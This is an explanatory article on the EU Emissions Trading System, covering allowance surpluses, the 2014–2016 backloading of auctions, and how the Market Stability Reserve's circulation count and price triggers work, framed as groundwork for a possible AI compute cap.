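# Backloading and the Market Stability Reserve: automatic supply adjustment in emissions trading, and whether it could keep an AI compute cap binding

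## How a surplus of allowances stops a cap from binding

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which opened in 2005, is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, which produce around 40% of the EU's emissions, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*. Like other "cap and trade" systems, it fixes total emissions and lets companies decide who emits by trading permits. By 2013 companies held far more permits than they needed, and the price of a permit had fallen to a few euros. The EU first postponed sales of new permits, then set up the Market Stability Reserve, which has withdrawn permits from sale by formula since 2019.

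### Permits, prices and the bank

The cap is the total number of permits, called allowances, that governments issue for a period. Each allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The EU's cap was 2,084 million allowances in 2013 and fell by about 38 million a year to 1,816 million in 2020, on the schedule in the *Annex to the Report on the functioning of the European carbon market* (2015) by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The decline is steeper now, at 4.3% a year for 2024 to 2027.

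Governments auction about 57% of allowances today, as Dwyer reports. They give companies the other 43% for free, to discourage them from moving production to countries with looser climate rules. After the end of each year, every company must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted. The deadline for 2012 emissions was 30 April 2013, and fewer than 1% of installations failed to surrender enough allowances, according to the European Commission's *EU ETS* (2013).

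A company that runs short of allowances can buy them from one with some to spare, and this trade produces the price. In the standard account, which Hintermann, Peterson and Rickels give in *Price and Market Behavior in Phase II of the EU ETS*, a firm cuts its emissions for as long as cutting costs less than buying an allowance. In theory, the price therefore settles at the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to stay under the cap.

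A cap is binding when it holds emissions below the level they would otherwise reach. If companies would have emitted 1,900 million tonnes anyway, a cap of 2,000 million changes nobody's behaviour, and an allowance with no future use is worth nothing.

Most allowances do have a future use, though, because since 2008 companies have been able to carry unused ones forward, even from one multi-year trading phase into the next (phase 2 ran from 2008 to 2012, phase 3 from 2013 to 2020). They may not borrow from a later phase. The allowances that companies have received but not yet used are called the bank. Kollenberg and Taschini (2016), in *Dynamic supply adjustment and banking under uncertainty*, explain that firms save money by holding allowances back if they expect the future cost of cutting emissions, discounted to today, to exceed today's cost.

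Banking is useful. A cold winter pushes emissions up and a windy one pushes them down, and with a bank in between neither need disturb the price much. Hintermann and colleagues point to the system's first phase, when companies could not carry allowances into the next one, and weather shocks did move the price. The cost of this smoothing is that one year's cap no longer determines much by itself. Companies look at the whole stretch of years over which they expect to hold a bank, and what they have to cut over that stretch is

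*emissions without any cap − allowances issued − allowances already in the bank.*

### A small numerical case

Suppose companies would emit 100 million tonnes a year for ten years without a cap. The cap starts at 98 million tonnes and falls by 2 million each year, reaching 80 million in the tenth. The more companies cut in a year, the more the last tonne costs to cut: €3 if they cut one million tonnes, €6 if they cut two million, and so on. For now, the example ignores interest and anything after year ten.

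Without a cap, companies would emit 1,000 million tonnes over the decade. The ten yearly caps add up to 890 million, so companies must cut 110 million. The cheapest way is to spread the cuts evenly, at 11 million a year, and the allowance price is €33 throughout.

If the caps stay the same but companies begin with 90 million allowances in the bank, a little under one year's emissions, they need to cut only 20 million tonnes in ten years, or 2 million a year, at a price of €6.

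| Bank at the start (million) | Cut needed over ten years (million tonnes) | Cut per year (million tonnes) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 11 | €33 |
| 45 | 65 | 6.5 | €19.50 |
| 90 | 20 | 2 | €6 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | €0 |

With a bank of 90 million allowances, emissions stay at 98 million tonnes every year, even in the tenth year, when the cap is 80 million. With a bank of 110 million, the cap does not bind at all, even though it falls every year.

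Interest lowers today's price further. Holding an allowance for later ties up money, so holders want a return. If they expect the price to rise too slowly to provide it, they sell, and today's price drops until the expected rise is steep enough. In the case with 90 million banked, a required return of 5% a year gives a price that starts at €4.77 and ends at €7.40. At 15%, it starts at €2.96 and ends at €10.40. The total cut is the same 20 million tonnes, but companies delay more of it when the required return is higher.

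The return that applies depends on who holds the banked allowances. Neuhoff, Schopp and colleagues (2012), in *Banking of Surplus Emissions Allowances*, found that power companies bought up the early surplus to cover their future carbon costs. Power companies sell electricity long before they generate it, and they like to hold the matching allowances, which economists call hedging demand. Once the surplus exceeds hedging demand, someone has to hold the rest as a speculation. A presentation by DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, puts the return that banks need on such holdings at 3–5%, and the return that speculative investors need at 10–15%. A large surplus can therefore lower today's price both by reducing the emissions cuts that companies need to make and by leaving some allowances with investors who need a higher return. Neuhoff and colleagues offered the second effect only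 as a possible explanation of the price fall at the time, and the size of the discount is hard to observe directly.

### The EU's bank in 2013

Companies carried 1,749,540,826 allowances into phase 3 when it began in January 2013. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) still uses this figure as the opening entry in its yearly count of the surplus. It was enough to cover about 94% of the 1,867 million tonnes that installations emitted in 2012. In May 2013 the Commission reported a larger surplus of almost two billion at the end of 2012, because it included phase 3 allowances that governments and the European Investment Bank had sold early.

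The surplus had built up quickly. In 2008, emissions exceeded that year's supply of allowances and credits by 24 million tonnes, roughly as expected under a working cap. Supply then exceeded emissions by 244 million tonnes in 2009, 285 million in 2010 and 450 million in 2011, according to the European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012).

The surplus had three causes. First, the recession cut emissions by 11.4% in 2009 alone, after governments had already decided how many allowances to issue. Second, companies could comply with international credits bought from emission-cutting projects abroad. They used about 1.1 billion of these in phase 2, and each credit let a company save an allowance for later. Third, even without the credits, governments put 406 million more allowances into circulation from 2008 to 2011 than companies needed to cover their emissions.

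Prices then fell, dropping below €10 in the second half of 2011. *Carbon price crash shows "urgent" reform needed to EU emissions trading*, from Out-Law News, reported a record low of €2.81 a tonne in January 2013. *Carbon prices fall to record low as MEPs vote against intervention*, from The Irish Times, reported a new low of €2.63 in April, when some analysts thought it might take as much as €50 to move users from coal to cleaner fuels. The price never reached zero. In theory, as Hintermann and colleagues explain, an allowance keeps some value as long as there is any chance that emissions will exceed the cap before it can no longer be used, and the EU's cap was due to keep falling after 2020.

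Despite the surplus, the cap still limited the total that companies could emit over the years, and the low price might simply have meant that the target had become cheap to meet. Kollenberg and Taschini set out the theory behind this view, in which trading should meet the target at the lowest cost so long as the regulator makes allowances available before companies need them. The European Parliament and Council rejected this view in *Decision (EU) 2015/1814 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), holding that the surplus was preventing the system from giving companies a reason to invest in low-carbon technology.

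The disagreement is mostly about how well the 2013 price reflected scarcity expected in the 2030s. If allowance holders are patient and believe the cap will stand, the price reflects that scarcity well, and a low price is informative. If they want a return of 15% a year, or suspect that governments will loosen the cap, the price may be only a few euros even though allowances will be scarce later, and a company choosing equipment that will run for thirty years will base its choice on that low price. Hintermann and colleagues concluded from their review of the research that nobody could say with confidence whether the allowance price was "right". The weak price also created a political problem. The European Commission observed in 2015 that it had made member states more likely to introduce separate national policies.

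### Why a fixed cap cannot correct itself

In most markets a glut partly corrects itself, because producers make less when the price falls. The supply of allowances does not adjust this way. The law fixes it years ahead, while demand changes with the economy, fuel prices, technology and other climate policies. In 2012 and 2013 supply even grew as demand fell, because early sales and leftover reserves were adding some 500 million allowances to the market, by the European Commission's estimate.

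The cap fell too slowly to remove the surplus. If emissions had stayed at their 2013 level of 1,895 million tonnes, the cap would have remained above them until 2018, adding to the bank each year until then. Over the eight years of phase 3, the caps total 15,603 million allowances, against 15,160 million tonnes of emissions at that constant level. The bank would have ended 2020 at about 2.2 billion allowances, larger than when phase 3 began. Emissions actually dropped again in 2014, which would have made the surplus bigger.

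A government in this position can change the cap by law, postpone supply, or adjust supply by rule.

The most direct remedy is to change the cap. In November 2012 the European Commission listed six possible structural reforms, including a tougher target for 2020, the permanent retirement of some allowances, a faster yearly decline in the cap and a minimum price. All six needed new legislation, and they would have worked at very different speeds. The tougher target would have meant removing around 1.4 billion allowances, most of the surplus. A faster decline works only gradually, and the European Parliament and Council judged that it alone would leave a surplus of about 2 billion allowances or more for over a decade. Retiring a fixed number of allowances corrects only the forecasting error that legislators already know about, so they would have to negotiate again after the next recession or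 surge in cheap wind power.

Postponing supply is easier to agree on because it doesn't remove any allowances permanently. The government withholds some allowances from auction and sells them later. The EU postponed auctions of 900 million allowances from 2014 to 2016, a step known as backloading. This can raise the price temporarily if it makes allowances scarce, but the total supply stays the same. When the European Commission proposed the measure, it acknowledged that the structural surplus would remain.

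Under a rule, legislators decide in advance how to measure the surplus and how auctions will change when it is too high or too low. They negotiate once, and the yearly adjustments then need no vote. In 2012 the European Commission floated a reserve that would take in allowances when the price fell too far, but warned that politicians and officials might then determine the carbon price. The 2015 law instead adjusts auctions based on the official count of allowances in circulation. Legislators wanted clear rules so that companies could predict what the reserve would do. The reserve still took years to start. The Commission proposed it in January 2014, legislators adopted it in October 2015, and it withdrew its first allowances in 2019, more than six years after the Commission had warned of a surplus of 2 billion.

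The following sections examine whether a rule of this kind can keep a cap binding as demand changes, without a new negotiation each time. They cover the EU's experience first, then a cap on the computing power used for AI. Governments could divide such a cap into tradable compute permits, and it too might stop binding if demand for permits turned out lower than its designers had expected.

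## Postponing auctions by a one-off decision, 2014–2016

The European Commission proposed backloading in July 2012, and it became law in February 2014. The allowance price moved a great deal, often on news about whether the plan would survive, even though in theory backloading should hardly have affected it, because the total number of allowances for phase 3 stayed the same.

### Nineteen months of votes

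The Commission could already set the timing of auctions, and had used this power in 2011 to bring some sales forward. But the EU ETS directive did not specify how to spread auctions over a trading period, so the Commission asked the European Parliament and the Council to add a sentence confirming its power. cep's *Backloading of CO2 Emission Allowances*, a briefing from a German think tank, quotes the sentence: "The Commission shall, where appropriate, adapt the timetable for each period". The wording set no limit on how many allowances the Commission could postpone, or how often. A separate draft regulation would change the auction timetable, but the Commission had not yet filled in the volumes.

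The European Commission was considering withholding 400, 900 or 1,200 million allowances. According to its *Impact Assessment* (2014), most of which dates from 2012, the smallest amount might not support the price at all, because the surplus was growing so quickly. The largest would support the price strongly until 2015, then push it down when the allowances returned to the market. Even with 900 million withheld, the Commission expected a surplus of more than 1 billion in 2015, about 200 million above its level at the end of 2011. Some respondents to the public consultation wanted far more withheld. SSE, a British energy company, thought restoring balance would take 2.6 billion.

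Parliament debated the new sentence on 15 April 2013, and the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's proceedings* (2013) summarises the speeches. Connie Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, argued that politicians had created the market and should correct it when their assumptions turned out wrong. Amalia Sartori, speaking for the industry committee, called the intervention unacceptable and warned that higher electricity costs would deepen the economic crisis. Some opponents wanted deeper reform instead, and feared that tampering with supply would undermine companies' confidence in the system, according to a parliamentary statement that Out-Law (2013) quoted. The Commission estimated that each €1 on the allowance price would add at most about €0.47 to the price of a megawatt-hour of electricity, so a €5 rise would add about €2.30.

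The next day Parliament rejected the proposal by 334 votes to 315, with 63 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Greenhouse gas emission allowance trading* (2013). Ten members switching sides would have reversed the result. Parliament then asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal, but the Commission said only that it would consider its options, and the proposal went back to the environment committee. An analyst at Point Carbon, a market research firm, called backloading "politically dead", Modern Power Systems reported.

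The price of allowances for delivery that December fell 35% in a day, from €4.76 to €3.09. *Influences from the European Parliament on EU Emissions Prices* (Deeney, Cummins and colleagues, 2016) found no larger one-day percentage fall between October 2007 and February 2014. Other accounts give larger figures. *EU-ETS will need tweaking after climate treaty* (2016), a press release from the Berlin research institute MCC, gives "almost 43 percent", which is probably the logarithmic change, ln(3.09/4.76) = −0.432. The 45% in Eco-Business' *Carbon market glut-fix plan wins backing in EU parliament* is consistent with a fall from €4.76 to €2.63, the low that The Irish Times reported. On 17 April the price fell as low as €2.46.

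Parliament accepted a narrower version on 3 July. It let the Commission change the timetable only once, in exceptional circumstances, for at most 900 million allowances, and only if an assessment showed no significant impact on industries that might move abroad. The price fell by as much as 24% before the vote that day but closed up 9.3% at €4.69, slightly below its level before the April vote. Governments had not yet agreed among themselves, partly because Germany was undecided ahead of its September election.

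The remaining steps went more smoothly. Parliament approved the final text in December, and the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1359/2013/EU* (2013) kept the July conditions. National experts on the EU's Climate Change Committee approved the new timetable on 8 January 2014, according to Mondaq's *On the road to EU carbon allowance back-loading*. Parliament could still have objected, but in February it voted not to.

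| Date | Question before Parliament | For backloading | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2013 | Open-ended power to change the timetable | 315 | 334 | 63 |
| 3 July 2013 | One change, at most 900 million | 344 | 311 | 46 |
| 10 December 2013 | Final text agreed with governments | 385 | 284 | 24 |
| 6 February 2014 | Whether to let the timetable through | 306 | 276 | 14 |

The later counts also come from Parliament's own records for July, December and February.

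### The schedule

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 176/2014* withheld 900 million allowances from auction over three years and scheduled their return for the last two years of the phase. The table, in millions of allowances, applies these changes to the auction volumes the European Commission estimated in 2012.

| Year | Planned auctions | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,044 | −400 | 644 |
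| 2015 | 1,092 | −300 | 792 |
| 2016 | 1,080 | −200 | 880 |
| 2017 | 1,067 | 0 | 1,067 |
| 2018 | 1,055 | 0 | 1,055 |
| 2019 | 1,043 | +300 | 1,343 |
| 2020 | 1,031 | +600 | 1,631 |
| 2014–2020 | 7,412 | 0 | 7,412 |

Auction volumes fell by 28% over the first three years, while the cap and the number of free allowances stayed the same. The Commission had wanted to start in 2013, when it expected the imbalance between supply and demand to peak, but political delay pushed the start to 2014. It narrowly kept the full 2014 cut of 400 million allowances. If the regulation had come into force after March, the Commission would have had to move at least 100 million of that cut to 2015 and 2016.

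### Why a change of timing should hardly matter

Companies with banked allowances can undo a postponement's effect on the price. If the price rises when auctions shrink, they can sell some of their banked allowances and plan to buy replacements more cheaply when the postponed ones are auctioned. Enough of these sales would return the price to its earlier level. The Commission itself made this argument in the impact assessment, and concluded that backloading would have only a limited effect in a perfect market.

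In the earlier ten-year example, companies with 90 million allowances in the bank cut 2 million tonnes a year and pay €6 per allowance. If the government withholds 10 million allowances in each of the first three years and auctions an extra 15 million in each of the last two, the bank shrinks faster but never runs out. At the end of year eight it holds 4 million allowances instead of 34 million. Companies can therefore still emit 98 million tonnes every year. They still have to cut 20 million tonnes in total, and the price is still €6.

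The result depends on the bank being large enough. If companies start with only 45 million banked allowances, they cut 6.5 million tonnes a year without the postponement, and the price is €19.50. With the postponement, the same cuts would leave them without enough allowances in year eight, and they cannot borrow from year nine, so they have to cut more in the early years. The price rises to about €21.40 for eight years, then drops to €12 when the postponed allowances arrive.

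The EU's bank of unused allowances was not at risk of running out by 2016, but it was unevenly spread. Power companies had to buy most of their allowances, while industrial companies held much of the surplus. With smaller auctions, power companies would need to buy more from industry. The Commission thought the price would depend on the premium industrial companies wanted before they would sell, which it had no way to estimate.

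Companies might also fail to look far enough ahead. In the earlier case with 90 million banked, if companies ignore everything after year eight, they count 818 million allowances against 800 million tonnes of emissions, so an allowance looks worthless. Withholding 30 million until after year eight reduces their count to 788 million, which gives a price of €4.50. These companies would treat a postponement beyond year eight as a permanent cut.

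Even companies that look ahead might doubt that the allowances will ever return. If they treat the 30 million as permanently gone, they need to cut 50 million tonnes over the decade, and the price rises from €6 to €15. If they think a return is possible but uncertain, the price should be somewhere in between. Such doubt was reasonable in 2013. The Commission had already listed the permanent retirement of allowances among its options for reform, and the electricity industry told the Commission that it could support backloading if decisions on longer-term targets were in sight.

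Withholding allowances could also raise the price by leaving fewer of them with speculators, who want a higher return. This effect reverses when the allowances come back to the market.

Nearly all market analysts expected the postponement to raise prices, and did not expect companies to cancel it out. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) reports that they forecast an average price of about €5.40 for 2013–2015 without backloading. With backloading, most forecast €6 to €13 for 2013, depending partly on the amount postponed, and the highest forecasts for the following years reached €20 if the Commission postponed 1,200 million allowances. These forecasts vary too widely to give a good estimate of the size of the effect. Economists who focus on total supply over time are more sceptical. Heijmans and Rosendahl argue that backloading failed to raise prices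 because, under the first version of the Market Stability Reserve, it delayed supply without changing the total and so created no extra scarcity.

### What the price reactions show

The 35% price fall in April 2013 looks hard to reconcile with the example of the patient companies, because if a postponement is worth nothing, rejecting it should not lower the price. Two groups of researchers have used event studies to examine this vote and other political decisions. An event study takes the return over the days around an announcement, subtracts the return that investors would expect on ordinary days, and treats the remainder, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news.

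Deeney and colleagues started with 37 decisions of the European Parliament related to emissions trading, from October 2007 to February 2014. They dropped eight that fell too close to other decisions. For the remaining 29, they followed the price from five trading days before the decision to five days after. They assumed an ordinary return of zero and used the 20 days before each window to estimate how much the price normally varied. A second version with a constant average return led to the same conclusions.

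| Average abnormal return, added up from five days before | All 29 decisions | Without 16 April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| To the day before the decision | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| To the day of the decision | −3.6% | −1.9% |
| To five days after | −6.0% | −4.4% |

These are log returns, which are close to ordinary percentages when changes are small. The falls before the decision are too small to distinguish from chance. The falls up to five days after it are statistically significant at the 1% level with or without the backloading vote, but that one vote accounts for almost two-thirds of the average drop on the day of a decision. The general decline in prices explains little of the falls, since the average return over the whole period was about −0.08% a day, or less than 1% over eleven days.

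The average in the table is hard to interpret because many of the 29 decisions had little to do with the supply of allowances. One was a resolution on an EU–US summit, and another concerned the integrity of wholesale energy markets. The list includes the April rejection and the December approval of backloading, but leaves out the July vote, after which the price rose. Deeney and colleagues found that prices fell by 7.9% around decisions that came from committees, the Commission or the Council, and by a statistically insignificant 2.4% around resolutions from party groups. They suggest that party groups publicise their plans, so traders are less surprised. Another possible explanation is that the party groups' resolutions, many of them about international climate conferences, had fewer practical consequences.

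Koch, Grosjean and colleagues (2016), in *Politics matters*, also examined 29 announcements, but all of theirs concerned the supply of allowances and so bear more directly on backloading. Their method allows the usual drivers of the price to change in importance over time, and does not rely on a single model being right. They found that the price fell sharply several times during the backloading process. It rose in response to the EU's policy packages for 2020 and 2030, but not to its roadmaps for 2050. Koch and colleagues think the drops reflect a loss of confidence in political support for reform, and probably in the EU ETS in general.

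I find that explanation plausible, but the price drops alone cannot establish it.

 

Before the vote, the price already reflected some chance of approval. The fall on rejection therefore measures

*probability of approval × (price if approved − price if rejected).*

The price fell by €1.67. If traders had thought approval was 50% likely, the gap between the prices with and without approval was €3.34, and approval would have raised the price to about €6.40. If they had thought it was 80% likely, the gap was about €2.10, and approval would have raised the price to only €5.20. Nobody observed that probability, so the size of the fall does not show how much traders thought backloading would add to the price.

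The price fall also does not show why traders valued the postponement. They may have had short horizons, expected the 900 million allowances never to return, or taken the rejection as a sign that Parliament would block every later reform as well. Each of these would produce the same fall on the same day, and in the last case the postponement could have been worth nothing in itself.

The MCC press release claims more than this evidence supports. Nicolas Koch, the lead researcher, says in it that the EU intended backloading to boost prices and that "the opposite happened". But the largest fall came when Parliament rejected the plan, which suggests that traders expected higher prices with backloading than without it. The release also attributes only 10% of the long price decline to the recession and renewable energy, and most of the price drops to politics. But price changes that a model of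 the economy doesn't explain could have causes other than politics, including changes in how long investors were willing to hold a surplus.

Event studies can also miss policies that affect prices. When Parliament backed the Market Stability Reserve in 2015, by 495 votes to 158, the price barely moved that day. *European political preferences for decarbonisation*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, concludes that traders had evidently anticipated the result. An event study of that day would find almost no effect, however much the reserve later changed prices.

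### The 900 million allowances go into the reserve

The Commission had proposed the reserve in January 2014, a month before it adopted the backloading timetable. According to EU Monitor, the proposal described backloading as a short-term measure. The reserve was meant to shrink the surplus, but the timetable would have added 900 million allowances to auctions in 2019 and 2020, raising auction volumes by 43% over the two years.

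Parliament and the Council removed the conflict in Decision (EU) 2015/1814, which set up the reserve and placed the 900 million allowances in it instead of returning them to auction. The total number of allowances still did not formally change, because the reserve could release them later under its own rules, but there was no longer a set date for their return.

This made backloading more useful than it would have been alone. Without backloading, companies would have held up to 900 million more banked allowances by the end of 2016, and the reserve would have had to withdraw them gradually from 2019. But it also made the timetable for postponed auctions less credible. The Commission had fixed the return dates in February 2014, and legislators cancelled them in October 2015, before the Commission had finished withholding the allowances. A company that trusted the law and sold some of its banked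 allowances in 2014, planning to buy them back cheaply in 2020, lost the extra supply it was counting on. Companies now have good reason to doubt the return date the next time a government postpones auctions.

The Commission had also chosen the amount from forecasts made in 2012, and could not adjust it as emissions changed. Decision No 1359/2013/EU allowed only one intervention. If another recession had begun in 2016, the Commission would have needed a new law to withhold more allowances.

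## Choosing and calculating the indicator that triggers adjustment

Backloading postponed the auction of a fixed number of allowances, but a reserve that adjusts auctions every year needs an up-to-date indicator. The obvious candidates are the number of unused allowances and the allowance price. The EU ETS mainly uses the number of unused allowances, which it measures as the total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC), but it also has a price clause for sudden spikes. US carbon markets use the price.

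### The official count for 2025

The TNAC is a running total that starts in 2008:

*TNAC = allowances issued and not placed in the reserve + international credits used − verified emissions − allowances cancelled.*

The European Commission published the figure for 2025 on 1 June 2026.

| Supply up to 31 December 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Allowances banked from phase 2 (2008–2012) | 1,749,540,826 |
| Free allowances, 2013–2025 | 9,229,697,547 |
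| Auctioned allowances, 2013–2025 | 8,779,406,500 |
| Allowances that governments used for national climate targets, 2021–2025 | 36,984,541 |
| Allowances sold to fund low-carbon projects (NER300) | 300,000,000 |
| International credits used, 2013–2020 | 497,248,017 |
| Total supply | 20,592,877,431 |

| Demand up to 31 December 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Verified emissions, 2013–2025 (tonnes) | 19,568,644,185 |
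| Cancelled allowances | 739,044 |
| Total demand | 19,569,383,229 |

Supply less demand gives a TNAC of 1,023,494,202.

The entries start in 2013 because the first line already sums up the previous five years. When phase 3 began, the EU replaced every leftover phase 2 allowance with a new one, so it knows exactly how many were in circulation then. That figure reflects the international credits that companies used in phase 2, so the last supply line covers only credits used in phase 3. This line no longer grows because companies have not been able to use credits since 2021.

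The line for national climate targets covers cancelled allowances, which legally count as in circulation although nobody holds them. Some governments may cancel part of their own auction volume, up to 100 million allowances in total between 2021 and 2030, to help meet their targets for emissions outside the EU ETS. If the cancelled allowances weren't counted, each cancellation would lower the TNAC, and the reserve might then withdraw fewer allowances from other auctions and undo part of the cancellation.

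On the demand side, the formula subtracts emissions instead of surrendered allowances because companies can surrender allowances months after the emissions they cover. The deadline for 2025 emissions is the end of September 2026, so on 31 December 2025 companies still held about a year's worth of allowances that they already owed. Subtracting emissions leaves only the allowances they were free to keep.

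Because the TNAC is a small difference between two very large totals, a 1% error in cumulative emissions, or 196 million tonnes, would change it by 19%. The Commission can correct some errors the following year because it recalculates the whole total annually. For example, the count for 2025 leaves out emissions that companies reported after the deadline of 31 March 2026, but the next count can include them. If the formula leaves out a whole category of emissions, however, the error stays in the total and grows every year.

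### Why allowances in the reserve drop out

The auction line includes only allowances that governments sold. The 900 million backloaded allowances do not appear in it, because they went into the reserve without reaching the market.

What happened in 2025 shows why this exclusion is necessary. The TNAC fell by about 125 million allowances during the year, from 1,148 million to 1,023 million, while governments moved 270 million allowances from auctions into the reserve. If they had auctioned those allowances and emissions had stayed the same, the TNAC would have risen by 145 million.

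A count that included the reserve would have shown the same rise. Withdrawals could not reduce that count, because moving an allowance from an auction to the reserve would leave the total unchanged. Withdrawals would therefore continue until emissions caught up with supply or no allowances were left to auction. The actual indicator excludes allowances in the reserve, so each withdrawal lowers it, and withdrawals stop once the surplus has shrunk enough.

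The indicator excludes allowances held in the reserve, although they may return to the market. The reserve held 400 million allowances on 1 January 2026. If companies expect a release in a few years, they will bank fewer allowances and cut emissions less today, just as they would if they expected larger auctions.

### The airlines' missing demand

Airlines joined the EU ETS in 2012 with their own allowances, and until 2024 the TNAC left out both these allowances and airline emissions. But airlines emitted more than their own allowances covered, so they bought general allowances from power stations and factories. Once an airline surrendered a general allowance, it could not be used again, but the TNAC still included it in supply without including the emissions it covered in demand.

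The TNAC therefore includes allowances that no longer exist. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (17 July 2026) would correct this by adding airlines' allowances and emissions for 2012–2023 to the calculation. The change would first apply in 2028 and would lower the TNAC for 2027 by about 173 million allowances, according to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) by ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets. The think tank Sandbag estimates airlines' net purchases over 2012–2025 at 248 million allowances. If the two estimates are comparable, about 75 million of those net purchases were made in 2024 and 2025, and the TNAC already takes them into account.

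At its present level, the TNAC triggers a withdrawal from the next round of auctions equal to its excess over 833 million, or 190 million allowances. Subtracting the missing 173 million would give a TNAC of about 850 million and a withdrawal of 17 million. Nine-tenths of the withdrawal that began in September 2026 is therefore due to counting allowances that airlines had already used.

Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) at the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, expect the correction to make the reserve more responsive. They also warn in *Out of balance* that the proposal as a whole would leave far more allowances than companies need in 2031–2040. The corrected count adds to supply, since a lower TNAC means smaller withdrawals and earlier releases. I still think the correction is right, because legislators who want a tighter market can openly set lower thresholds instead of relying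 on an error in the count.

### The same bank at two different prices

Even a perfectly accurate total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC) would not show why companies hold them. A bank of 1 billion allowances could have little effect on the price if power companies need 900 million for hedging, but could push it down if they need only 400 million and speculators have to hold the rest. As coal and gas generation shrinks, hedging demand is likely to fall, and the same TNAC will represent a larger surplus.

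Companies also bank allowances because they expect them to become scarce. The ten-year example from the first section shows how misleading this can make the indicator. Suppose companies start with no bank, and so cut 11 million tonnes a year at a price of €33. Because the early caps are looser than the late ones, they have saved 25 million allowances by the end of year five.

Two events could raise that bank to 40 million. In the first, a recession lowers the emissions that companies would have produced without a cap by 6 million tonnes in each of the first five years. Companies then have to cut only 80 million tonnes over the decade, and the price falls to €24. In the second, the government announces at the start that it will remove 30 million allowances from the last two years. Companies then have to cut 140 million tonnes and start cutting early, and the price rises to €42.

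| | Yearly emissions, years 1–5 (million tonnes) | Bank after year five (million) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 89 | 25 | €33 |
| Recession in years 1–5 | 86 | 40 | €24 |
| Tighter caps in years 9–10 | 86 | 40 | €42 |

Emissions and the bank are identical in the last two rows. A regulator who looked only at the TNAC could not tell them apart, and would withdraw the same number of allowances in both. The withdrawal would offset some of the slack that the recession caused, but it would make an already tight market tighter in the other case. The price moves in opposite directions, so it separates the two cases immediately. (Companies would also anticipate the withdrawals, which the example ignores and which can produce perverse results of its own.)

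The TNAC also excludes everything that happens after 31 December, such as a new climate law, a war that raises gas prices or a wave of factory closures, even though such events can immediately change the expected value of allowances.

### Up to 32 months from emissions to auctions

The calculation needs verified emissions data, which take months to collect. The adjustment then runs over a further year.

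| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January–December 2025 | Companies emit |
| 31 March 2026 | Deadline for reporting verified emissions |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission publishes the TNAC |
| September 2026–August 2027 | Governments auction 190,494,202 fewer allowances, one-twelfth of them each month |

The shortest delay is eight months, from the end of December 2025 to the first reduced auctions. The longest is 32 months, from the start of January 2025 to the last reduced auctions. The delay from the middle of the emissions year to the middle of the adjustment is about 20 months.

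The pandemic illustrates the delay. Emissions dropped from March 2020, but the first TNAC to reflect this came out in May 2021 and changed auctions only from September 2021, eighteen months after the first lockdowns. The allowance price had fallen by about a third within weeks of those lockdowns and recovered by summer 2020.

The delay also makes successive withdrawals overlap. When the Commission took its count for 31 December 2025, governments still had 184 million allowances to withhold by August 2026 under the previous year's decision. The new TNAC does not subtract these, so the surplus could already be much smaller when the next withdrawal starts. This delay is fairly harmless when a surplus takes years to build up, as it did after 2008, but with a shorter shock the reserve may still be withdrawing allowances after demand has recovered.

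### Triggers that compare the price with its own past

Several governments use a price trigger to avoid the delay. The easiest kind to agree on compares the current price with earlier prices, because nobody has to decide what the correct price is.

The EU ETS has had such a clause, Article 29a of its directive, since before the reserve existed. The original version required the Commission to call a meeting with governments if the price stayed above three times its average over the previous two years for more than six months. They could then release allowances if they thought that market fundamentals did not explain the rise. Since a 2023 reform, the reserve automatically releases 75 million allowances if the average price over six months is more than 2.4 times the average for the two years before. The Commission's July 2026 proposal does not change this clause.

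The clause responds to how fast the price rises, regardless of its level. A jump from €10 to €24.50 would trigger it, while a jump from €80 to €190 would not. Since the two-year average rises along with the price, a steady increase would have to more than double the price every year to reach the threshold. The clause can add allowances when the price soars but cannot withdraw them when the price collapses, so it does not help keep a cap binding.

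The UK copied the original EU approach when it opened its carbon market in 2021, with lower thresholds for the first two years. The price reached the threshold in December 2021 and again in January 2022. Each time, the UK's governments had to decide whether to intervene, and they chose not to. The UK also set a minimum auction price of £22, a protection against low prices that the EU ETS lacks. This combination may not last, because the UK is negotiating a link between its market and the EU's.

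South Korea's triggers cover both high and low prices, but also leave the decision to officials. A government committee may intervene if the price is at least three times its two-year average for six months, at least twice that average in a month of unusually heavy trading, or below 40% of that average. The committee can then release extra allowances, limit how many a company may hold, or impose a temporary maximum or minimum price. It imposed a temporary minimum in 2021, after the price slumped. For the phase that began in 2026, the government announced plans for a market stability reserve that would follow rules set in advance, much more like the EU's.

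Discretion lets officials ignore a false alarm, as the UK may have done. But traders then have to guess what officials will do, which is the problem automatic adjustment was meant to remove.

### Triggers at a fixed price

The EU's second carbon market, ETS2, will cover fuel for buildings, road transport and smaller industry from 2028. It too has relative price clauses, but it also has a fixed threshold of €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, close to €60 in today's money. If the average auction price exceeds that threshold for two months, the ETS2 reserve releases allowances.

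The original 2023 law set the release at 20 million allowances. Legislators have doubled it to 40 million, and EU ministers gave final approval on 9 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), provides for a second 40 million release if prices meet the condition twice within twelve months, which would put up to 80 million allowances on the market in a year. Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026) describes this as a quadrupling of the annual maximum.

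ETS2 also has a quantity trigger, which releases allowances when fewer than 260 million are in circulation, but its count starts from zero in January 2028. If the Commission follows the older market's timetable, it will publish the first count in mid-2029. That count would affect auctions from September 2029, so only the price triggers could act in the first twenty months.

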